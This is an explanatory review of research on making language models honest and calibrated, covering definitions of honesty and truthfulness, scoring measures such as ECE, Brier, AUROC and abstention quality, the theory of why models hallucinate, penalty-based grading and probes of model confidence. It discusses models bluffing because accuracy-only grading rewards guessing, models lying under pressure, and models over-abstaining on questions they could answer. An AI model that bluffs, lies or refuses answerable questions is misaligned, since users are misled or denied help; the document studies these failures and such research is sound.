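# Structured reasoning frameworks for AI honesty and the limits of a model's knowledge: do they produce better calibrated answers?

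## What counts as an honest and calibrated answer, and how it is scored

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They answer factual questions fluently whether or not they have the information, and their wrong answers tend to read just like their right ones. To make the answers more honest, researchers have proposed many frameworks, which are fixed sets of steps, principles or rewards given in a prompt or in training. It is hard to tell from a headline result what a framework has achieved, since a model may look more honest because it knows more, because it states its confidence more accurately, or only because it declines more questions.

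A framework can act on a model through prompting, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Prompting puts instructions before the question and leaves the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model on examples of the responses developers want, such as "I don't know" after a question beyond the model's reach, until it gives such responses a high probability. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which questions deserve which response. Reinforcement learning needs no example responses. The model produces its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and training shifts the parameters towards answers that scored higher. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe the standard reward for models that reason before answering as 1 if the answer matches the reference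 and 0 if it does not.

Several types of framework recur. Confidence prompts ask the model to reason about how sure it is and give a probability with its answer. Self-critique prompts, such as *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (2025), have the model criticise its draft and revise it. Other prompts state principles of honest assertion or announce a penalty for wrong answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does both and also asks for a confidence figure. Fine-tuning frameworks train the model on written examples of admitted ignorance or of a formal procedure of inquiry. Some reinforcement learning methods reward stated confidence that matches the outcome, while others reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. A last type trains models to report their own errors and misconduct.

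### Truth, belief and confidence

Truthfulness relates what a model states to the world, and honesty relates what it states to what it believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write both as conditions on every statement S, and add a third condition that links belief to the world:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
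- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system with only true beliefs is truthful, but neither honesty nor truthfulness guarantees the other. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" whenever someone asks in neutral terms for the capital of Australia. That answer is honest but false. If a user presses the model to say "Canberra" and it complies, the answer is true but dishonest, because it contradicts the answer the model gives to neutral questions.

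Calibration belongs to a set of answers, not to a single one. A model's stated confidence is the probability of being right that it writes out with an answer, and the model is well calibrated if that probability agrees with how often the answers are right. In symbols, for every level of confidence p,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

A calibrated model is correct on four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A model can easily be truthful without being calibrated, or the reverse. If it answers every question correctly but reports only 50% confidence each time, it is truthful and badly calibrated. A model that gives a hundred answers at 60% confidence and gets sixty right is perfectly calibrated, even though forty of its answers are false.

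Honesty in its fuller sense means that a model reports both what it believes and how confident it is. A model can do this and still be poorly calibrated. If it is 90% sure of its answers and reports 90%, it is honest even when only 60% of them are right, but it is overconfident. A model can also be calibrated without being honest. Suppose 60% of its answers are right overall and it reports 60% confidence in every one, although it is much surer of some than of others. It is then perfectly calibrated but misreports its confidence on nearly every question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026), which proposes an "Epistemic Honesty Quotient" for released models, also separates honesty from correctness, noting that a dishonest model can often be right and an honest one occasionally wrong.

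All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs, which is contested. Evans and colleagues see this difficulty as a reason to hold AI systems to truthfulness, since an evaluator can check a statement against the world without settling what the system believes. They also see a loophole in rewarding honesty alone. If training rewards both a falsehood and consistency with belief, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, instead use a working definition of belief, which is the answer a model consistently gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive. They ask each question three times in neutral form and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and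 is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Under this definition, a model's honesty does not depend on how well informed it is. The definition of belief measures consistency of behaviour, which is probably as close to belief as an outside test can come.

Authors define "honesty" differently, so the word in a paper's title may not mean what a reader expects. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found definitions ranging from never stating what one does not believe to a broad term covering truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and explainability. The survey's own definition combines self-knowledge (recognising what one knows and does not know) and self-expression (conveying faithfully what one knows). Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, uses "truthful" for a model that sincerely asserts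 only what it believes, which Evans and colleagues call "honest". Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models provide accurate and factual information, which a model can pass simply by knowing more.

Evans and colleagues point out that a system that believes nothing and states nothing satisfies all three of their conditions. Silence therefore counts as perfectly honest, so each honesty measurement below needs a second score for how much the model still answers.

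### The knowledge boundary

Whether a model should stay silent depends on its knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer reliably and those it cannot. Some questions have no known answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, which *BeHonest* (2024) includes in its set of honesty tests. Others have known answers that a particular model lacks, for example because they concern obscure facts or events after its training data ends.

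A model may be able to recognise by their wording many questions that nobody can answer, since questions about the far future or about matters of taste resemble one another. The wording of a question about a minor politician's birthplace doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, so the model has to use some information about itself to decide when to decline. Success on questions nobody can answer is therefore weak evidence that a model knows its own limits.

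The boundary of a model's knowledge depends on how questions are phrased. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if at least one phrasing of the question gets the right answer with probability above a set threshold, which must be more than one half. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, keeps a similar boundary and adds a stricter one, which requires the model to succeed on every phrasing the evaluator tries. Facts that fall between the two are ones the model holds but produces only with some prompts. A framework that happens to supply a better prompt will turn some of these misses into correct answers, which helps users but doesn't make the model better at judging what it knows.

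Evaluators can sort questions into known and unknown in two ways. One is to use the same sorting for every model. According to Li and colleagues, the SelfAware benchmark counts questions drawn from Wikipedia as known because training data usually include Wikipedia. But models do not retain everything in their training data, so a given model may be unable to answer some of these "known" questions. The other way is to sort the questions separately for each model, by sampling several answers to each question and calling it known if the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold. *BeHonest* approximates the boundary between known and unknown this way for part of its tests. Sampling per model is slower, and the label of a borderline question depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold, but it is the better method because it measures what each model knows.

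A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks knowledge, not because it judges the request harmful. It over-abstains when it declines a question it would have answered correctly. Some tests cannot detect over-abstention. Li and colleagues count all 930 questions in the HoneSet benchmark as ones a model should not simply answer, so a program that declined everything would get a perfect refusal rate on it.

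### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose a model answers N questions. Let $q_i$ be its stated confidence in answer i, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - o_i)^2.$$

A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the score usable as a training reward.

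Expected calibration error (ECE) works on groups. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, often ten, and sort the answers into bins $B_m$ by stated confidence. In each bin take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

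Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and gives 90% confidence each time. All ten answers fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.30. The Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model instead gives 60% each time, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The model is now perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, but a user still cannot tell the six right answers from the four wrong ones, because all ten have the same confidence.

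Discrimination is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. Both versions of the ten-question model score 0.5 because each gives all its answers the same confidence, 90% in one version and 60% in the other, so the user can't use it to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

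A model can also rank its answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. Suppose it assigns 95% confidence to each of its six right answers and 85% to each of its four wrong ones. AUROC is now 1, because every right answer outranks every wrong one. ECE, with ten bins, is 0.37, worse than at the start, because the model assigns 85% confidence to answers that are all wrong. The Brier score, 0.29, falls between those of the two flat versions because it reflects both calibration and ranking. It is therefore a good single summary, but when it falls, one has to check ECE and AUROC to learn why.

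In real systems, too, the method with the better AUROC can have the worse calibration. Damani and colleagues took one model's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and compared different ways of assigning confidence to them. Using the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer produced an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A simple classifier reading the model's final layer produced an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The first method is better for deciding which answers to hold back, despite its very poor calibration. With the second, a user can estimate roughly how often to expect an error but can hardly tell which answers are wrong.

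Li and colleagues mention that ECE depends on the width of the bins and that very uneven bins distort it. In the example with the 95% and 85% answers, widening the bins from a tenth to a fifth puts all ten answers into one bin and lowers the ECE from 0.37 to 0.31, although the answers and their confidence levels are unchanged. Small differences in ECE between studies with different binning therefore mean little.

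### Scoring what the model withholds

Once a model may abstain, two further numbers describe what the user sees. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. The false-answer rate is the share of wrong answers among those it gives:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{false-answer rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{answers given}}.$$

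If the ten-question model abstains on four questions, three of which it would have got wrong, it answers six and gets one wrong. Its coverage is then 0.6, and its false-answer rate falls from 0.40 to 1/6, or about 0.17.

A lower false-answer rate alone does not show that a model chose well which answers to withhold. Zong and colleagues found an extreme case when they told a small model, Llama-3-8B, to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Its false-answer rate on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known facts, fell from 0.68 to 0.12, but it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

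To separate good choices from mere reticence, one has to know what the model would have said. Zong and colleagues use a test in two stages. The model first answers or abstains; after each abstention they make it give its best guess, and they mark the guess. From the marks they compute the share of would-be errors that the model withheld and the share of would-be correct answers that it gave. Abstention quality, J, is the sum of the two minus 1:

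$$J = P(\text{withheld} \mid \text{would be wrong}) + P(\text{given} \mid \text{would be right}) - 1.$$

A J of 1 means the model withheld every error and nothing else, and a J of 0 means its abstentions had no connection with its errors. A negative J means it withheld correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. In the example, the model withheld three of four errors and gave five of six correct answers, so J = 0.75 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.58. If it had withheld four answers at random, it would on average have withheld 40% of its errors and given 60% of its correct answers, for an expected J of 0. Its expected false-answer rate would have stayed at 0.40. In the extreme case above, Llama-3-8B had a J of 0.006.

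J is an estimate, because the guess an evaluator elicits after an abstention may differ from the answer the model would have given at first. It is still far more informative than the false-answer rate alone.

### Telling the possible effects apart

The table lists the variants of the ten-question model. The last row adds one that still has 90% confidence in every answer but gets eight questions right. The confidence scores cover all ten answers, including guesses that the evaluator extracts after an abstention. For random abstention, the last two figures are expected values.

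| Behaviour | Right, if all answered | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Coverage | False-answer rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% each time | 6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Says 60% each time | 6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Says 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 6 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Says 90%, withholds three errors and one right answer | 6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
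| Says 90%, withholds four at random | 6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Says 90% each time, knows more | 8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the last row, the model still says 90% every time, but its ECE has dropped by two thirds because its accuracy has risen towards that figure. Any framework that raises the accuracy of an overconfident model will therefore seem to calibrate it. Abstention can also make a model seem better calibrated. If an evaluator computes ECE only over the answers the model gave, the model that withholds three errors and one right answer improves from 0.30 to 0.07, even though it also says 90% every time.

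So for each study of a framework there are four things to ask:

- Did it raise accuracy? The share of right answers must go up when the model answers everything, abstentions included.
- Did it improve calibration? ECE must fall by more than any change in accuracy or in the selection of answers would explain. A rise in AUROC is a separate gain, in discrimination.
- Did it improve the choice of what to withhold? J must rise, or the false-answer rate must fall when one compares methods at equal coverage.
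- Did it only raise abstention? Coverage then falls while J stays near zero, whatever happens to the number of false answers.

Answering the last two questions requires some record of what the model would have said instead of "I don't know". Researchers can get one by forcing the model to guess or, less directly, by asking the same model the same questions without the framework. A study that reports only how often the model declined, or how few errors remained among the answers it gave, can't show whether the framework improved the model's judgment of its own limits.

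## Arguments from theory: why models guess, and what honest assertion requires

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data, helps explain why a model gives a false answer instead of "I don't know." Philosophers who study assertion ask when a speaker is entitled to state something as fact.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model trained this way should be expected to produce false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof compares producing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

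Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements, which occur with probabilities p(x). After pretraining, the model produces statement x with probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. For the judging task, draw half the test items from the training distribution and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test if one accepts a statement as valid when $\hat{p}(x)$ exceeds 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Call the share of wrong verdicts $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". Then

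$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the accepted statements' total probability under the model and under the training distribution.

The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid statements separately. Each error that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The valid statements that the model rejects make up half as large a share of the test as of the training distribution. The model gives all rejected statements the same total probability as the training distribution does, within δ. Each rejected statement gets at most 1/|E|, so valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors account for the rest. Adding the two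 parts gives the inequality.

Suppose that the birthdays of 1,000 people are equally likely to come up in text, and that a model's training sample includes 800 of them. The model gives each of those 800 correct statements a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads a probability of 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. It accepts the 800 correct statements it has seen and rejects everything else, including 200 correct statements, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. With |V|/|E| at about 0.003 and δ at 0, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.197 on the error rate, and the actual rate is 0.199.

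The model could avoid these errors by never giving a date for the other 200 people. The 800 statements would then have a total probability of 1 instead of 0.8, δ would be 0.2, and the bound would fall below zero. But pretraining tends to push δ close to zero, because rescaling the total probability of the accepted statements would lower the training loss whenever that total is too high or too low.

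Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, and an earlier paper by two of them is titled *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. This calibration concerns the probabilities with which a model produces text, not the confidence it states. A model that says "I don't know" about the 200 people and correctly gives the other 800 dates with 100% confidence has perfectly calibrated stated confidence and a δ of 0.2. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out frameworks that aim for accurate stated confidence.

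For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a number. The error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once. Their share matters because it estimates how much the sample missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing: a sample with many one-off items has probably left many others out. With N training examples and a singleton share sr, the bound that holds with at least 99% probability is

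$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, 364 for a birthday. With δ at zero and a billion examples, a singleton share of 20% gives a floor of about 19%. With a million examples the floor is under 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a great deal of data. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the floor, because the proof already allows for such responses.

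Models get some questions wrong even when they aren't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and correctly counts one. Models process text in chunks of several letters, so counting letters is hard unless they spell the word out first. A framework that makes a model reason can therefore raise accuracy by correcting a miscount, but it cannot supply a birthday that was never in the training text.

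*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper in *Nature*, reports that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons and errors. It also discusses invented references, a well-known failure that fits the theory less well because publications usually appear many times in training text, so models should seldom get them wrong. The paper suggests that the model may represent such facts poorly. That explanation lets the theory fit many patterns of error after the fact, and its firmest prediction is the one about singletons.

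A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out that the framework in the earlier Kalai and Vempala paper does not define truth by meaning. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theorem lets the analyst decide which statements are valid, but it assumes error-free training text, so it does not cover models that repeat common misconceptions from their training data. Kalai and colleagues treat repeating such misconceptions as a separate cause of error.

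The floor applies only to pretrained models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Later training could in principle teach them to do so.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability q of being right, a guess scores q points on average and an abstention scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever q is above zero. The ten-question model from the previous section scores 6 if it answers everything. If it withholds three errors and one correct answer, it scores only 5, even though it gives one wrong answer instead of four.

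Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, offers partial credit, though its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair response containing false statements. They also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

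Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models by their benchmark scores, and so end up selecting for guessing. This is plausible, but neither paper isolates the effect. Doing so would require training or selecting otherwise similar models under different scoring rules.

### The confidence-target rule

The remedy they propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost L. The expected score for answering is

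$$q - (1-q)L,$$

which is positive only when q > L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2. The ten-question model now scores −6 if it answers everything and 2 if it withholds the three errors and one correct answer. Awarding t points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive.

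Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated because a hidden one forces a compromise between caution, which scores better if the penalty turns out to be high, and boldness, which scores better if it turns out to be low. When the question states the penalty, the best policy at every threshold t is to answer exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. They call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test for it by varying t, without asking the model for a probability.

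The rule gives higher scores to models with good discrimination, but following it doesn't improve a model's discrimination. The version of the ten-question model that always gives 60% confidence scores best by answering every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. Even though it then follows the rule perfectly, its abstention quality J is 0 at both thresholds.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. When the question did not mention scoring, this check lowered the accuracy of all four models, including from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The table gives accuracy when the question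 told the model to make its best guess, followed by average scores with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty raised every score, and more abstention alone can't explain this. At the accuracies in the first column, models that answered every question would score 0.42, 0, −0.02 and −0.08 with a penalty of 1. Abstaining at random would only move those scores towards zero. All four models did better than random abstention would, so they must have had some ability to identify questions they were likely to get wrong.

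The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but still far too little when errors carried larger penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above the threshold would average zero or better, so these models answered many questions on which their chance was too low.

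Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely attach a threshold to a real question, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912".

### Knowledge as a norm of assertion

Without a stated penalty, a model needs some default standard for when to state an answer outright. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposes the strict rule that you must assert something only if you know it. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any statement, and why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. It would also explain why someone holding one of a million lottery tickets doesn't seem entitled to state flatly, before the draw, that it will lose, despite having overwhelming grounds for thinking so.

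If the lottery argument is right, the knowledge norm differs from every confidence target, because no probability short of certainty is enough for a flat statement. A model with a 95% chance of being right is allowed to answer under a 90% target but may still not meet Williamson's standard. It can often meet the standard by hedging, since a speaker can know "It is probably 1912" without knowing "It is 1912". On this view, a model with good information about its own reliability could properly make hedged statements even where it should not give a flat answer. Other philosophers find the norm too demanding and hold that reasonable belief is enough.

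DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, reaches a similar standard for language models without citing Williamson. On this account, anyone who asserts something presents themselves as being in a position to claim it. A model that has no access to shipping data violates this norm if it promises a parcel within five working days, even if the parcel arrives in time. DeVilling proposes that the force of a model's statements should be in proportion to the evidence behind them, so that the ratio of confidence to evidence is close to 1, but concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence.

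DeVilling also argues that calibration is not enough. Suppose a model has an internal probability of 70% for each of 50 answers, gets 35 right, and phrases every one as "The answer is X". Its probabilities are calibrated, but the user sees only unqualified assertions, 30% of them false. This is a sound objection to crediting a model for probabilities that the user never sees. It is much weaker against calibrated stated confidence, since a user who saw "70%" beside each answer would know how likely it was to be right.

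DeVilling blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Raters like fluent, complete answers, and DeVilling concludes that truth has no influence on the reward. That conclusion is too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. DeVilling offers illustrative examples but no data on how much the raters' preferences contribute to overconfidence.

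### Humility without motives

DeVilling calls the missing quality intellectual humility and describes it as a set of behaviours. A humble model would recognise the edges of its training data, match the uncertainty it expresses to its actual confidence, decline to assert what it can't justify, and cite sources where a claim depends on them. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) also want AI systems to have humility, along with truthfulness and a readiness to revise beliefs. They define humility as recognising and being honest about the limits of one's knowledge.

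In the philosophical accounts that DeVilling draws on, virtue requires more than behaviour. Linda Zagzebski, in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), defines a virtue as a lasting, acquired excellence that combines a characteristic motivation with reliable success in achieving its aim. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, in *Intellectual Virtues* (2007), describe intellectual humility largely as a lack of concern for one's own status, in contrast to vanity and arrogance. A system with no motives cannot have a virtue in Zagzebski's sense, and if it has no concern for status, it is humble in Roberts and Wood's sense only trivially, as any object without motives would be.

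Marchal and colleagues take this objection seriously and mention scholars who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions as humans do. They also accept that current systems pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else. For example, a model may check that a citation exists only because its reward depends on factual accuracy. They reply that if a system reliably behaves as a humble person would, it serves the same purpose for the people who depend on it, whatever its internal states.

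This reply is enough for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, provided the behaviour is reliable. Caring about the truth is part of what makes a person's humility carry over from one situation to another. Someone who admits ignorance only when a teacher is marking them is not humble, and will probably bluff elsewhere. If a model lacks that motive, we have to test whether its behaviour carries over to kinds of question that its training did not cover. Marchal and colleagues themselves call the honest behaviour of current models limited and brittle. Words such as "humility" can therefore describe what a framework aims at, but success on questions like those used in training doesn't show that a model has the disposition.

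### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written similar norms into the documents that guide training. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude's uncertainty should fit the evidence and reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official bodies. Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The last requirement covers both excessive hedging and bluffing. It also addresses DeVilling's complaint, since it concerns what the model conveys to the user.

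According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. Under the confidence-target rule, any penalty above zero for a wrong answer produces the same ranking, so the ranking is consistent with a model that answers at 5% confidence and with one that waits for 95%. A developer who wants to train or test for the ranking still has to choose how large the penalty should be.

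### From a reward to behaviour

Theory can show, without an experiment, which behaviour a scoring rule favours. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model with accurate estimates of its chances does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Experiments are needed to show whether a prompt or a training run produces that behaviour. To behave this way, the model must hold some information about which of its answers are right, and its responses must depend on that information, including on unfamiliar kinds of question.

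A penalty stated in a prompt has an effect only if earlier training has made the model responsive to such text, because nobody deducts points while the model is answering. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that users cannot assume a model's output will show humility and have to elicit it through careful prompting. They add that even the best prompt can only make an accurate answer more likely. Their paper doesn't test how well such prompting works. In the SimpleQA experiment, where the question stated the penalty for an error, the models moved toward the behaviour the rule rewards but still fell well short of it.

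## Measurements inside the model: whether it holds a signal of what it knows

A model could hold information about which of its answers are right without using it, so researchers test separately whether the information is there and whether the model's responses depend on it.

The simplest measure is the probability the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the option it picks. The raw probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers apply temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for all options by a constant, fitted on separate questions, before converting them to probabilities. This improves calibration and leaves discrimination almost unchanged.

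A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model answers a question correctly, based on the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. To train one, researchers record the activations for many questions and label each question by whether the model got it right. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness. However, the model may not use that information, and the probe may only have learned that questions about obscure people tend to be hard.

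To find out which internal signals the model uses, researchers alter its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In steering, for example, they subtract the average activations for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, then add the difference to the model's activations as it processes a new question.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and introduced two estimates. One, P(True), concerns a particular answer. The model proposes an answer, then is shown that answer and asked whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

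P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples. With twenty worked examples, it was reasonably calibrated. Answers that the largest model then rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as code.

The models' accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. It could weigh concrete answers against each other but was poor at recognising when all of them were wrong, a skill closer to what abstention requires.

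P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia set, and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. They also tested it on other kinds of task. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on the first four tasks together. Neither training set included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

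| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (story completion) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The clearest failure was on LAMBADA, where the trivia-trained model gave low scores to everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning a probability of 50% every time. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were at the wrong level. Discrimination thus carried over to new tasks to some extent, but calibration often did not.

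P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than whether this model knows the answer. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, of the same size but with different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's average was 0.409 on A's questions and 0.477 on its own. Each model's P(IK) therefore partly reflected its own knowledge, but the gaps were only about six percentage points, and much of P(IK)'s success probably came from general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues also had to retrain the whole model to produce P(IK), so the results show what training can get out of a model more than what the model already uses.

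### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether models use such a signal when deciding whether to abstain. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to four-option multiple choice and ran the experiment in four phases.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options, so the researchers could measure their confidence before letting them abstain. GPT-4o, the model they analysed most fully, got 63.7% right. In the second phase, the researchers added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it abstained on far better than their difficulty, their wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. GPT-4o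 abstained about half the time when its rescaled answer probability was 77%, and more often when the probability was lower.

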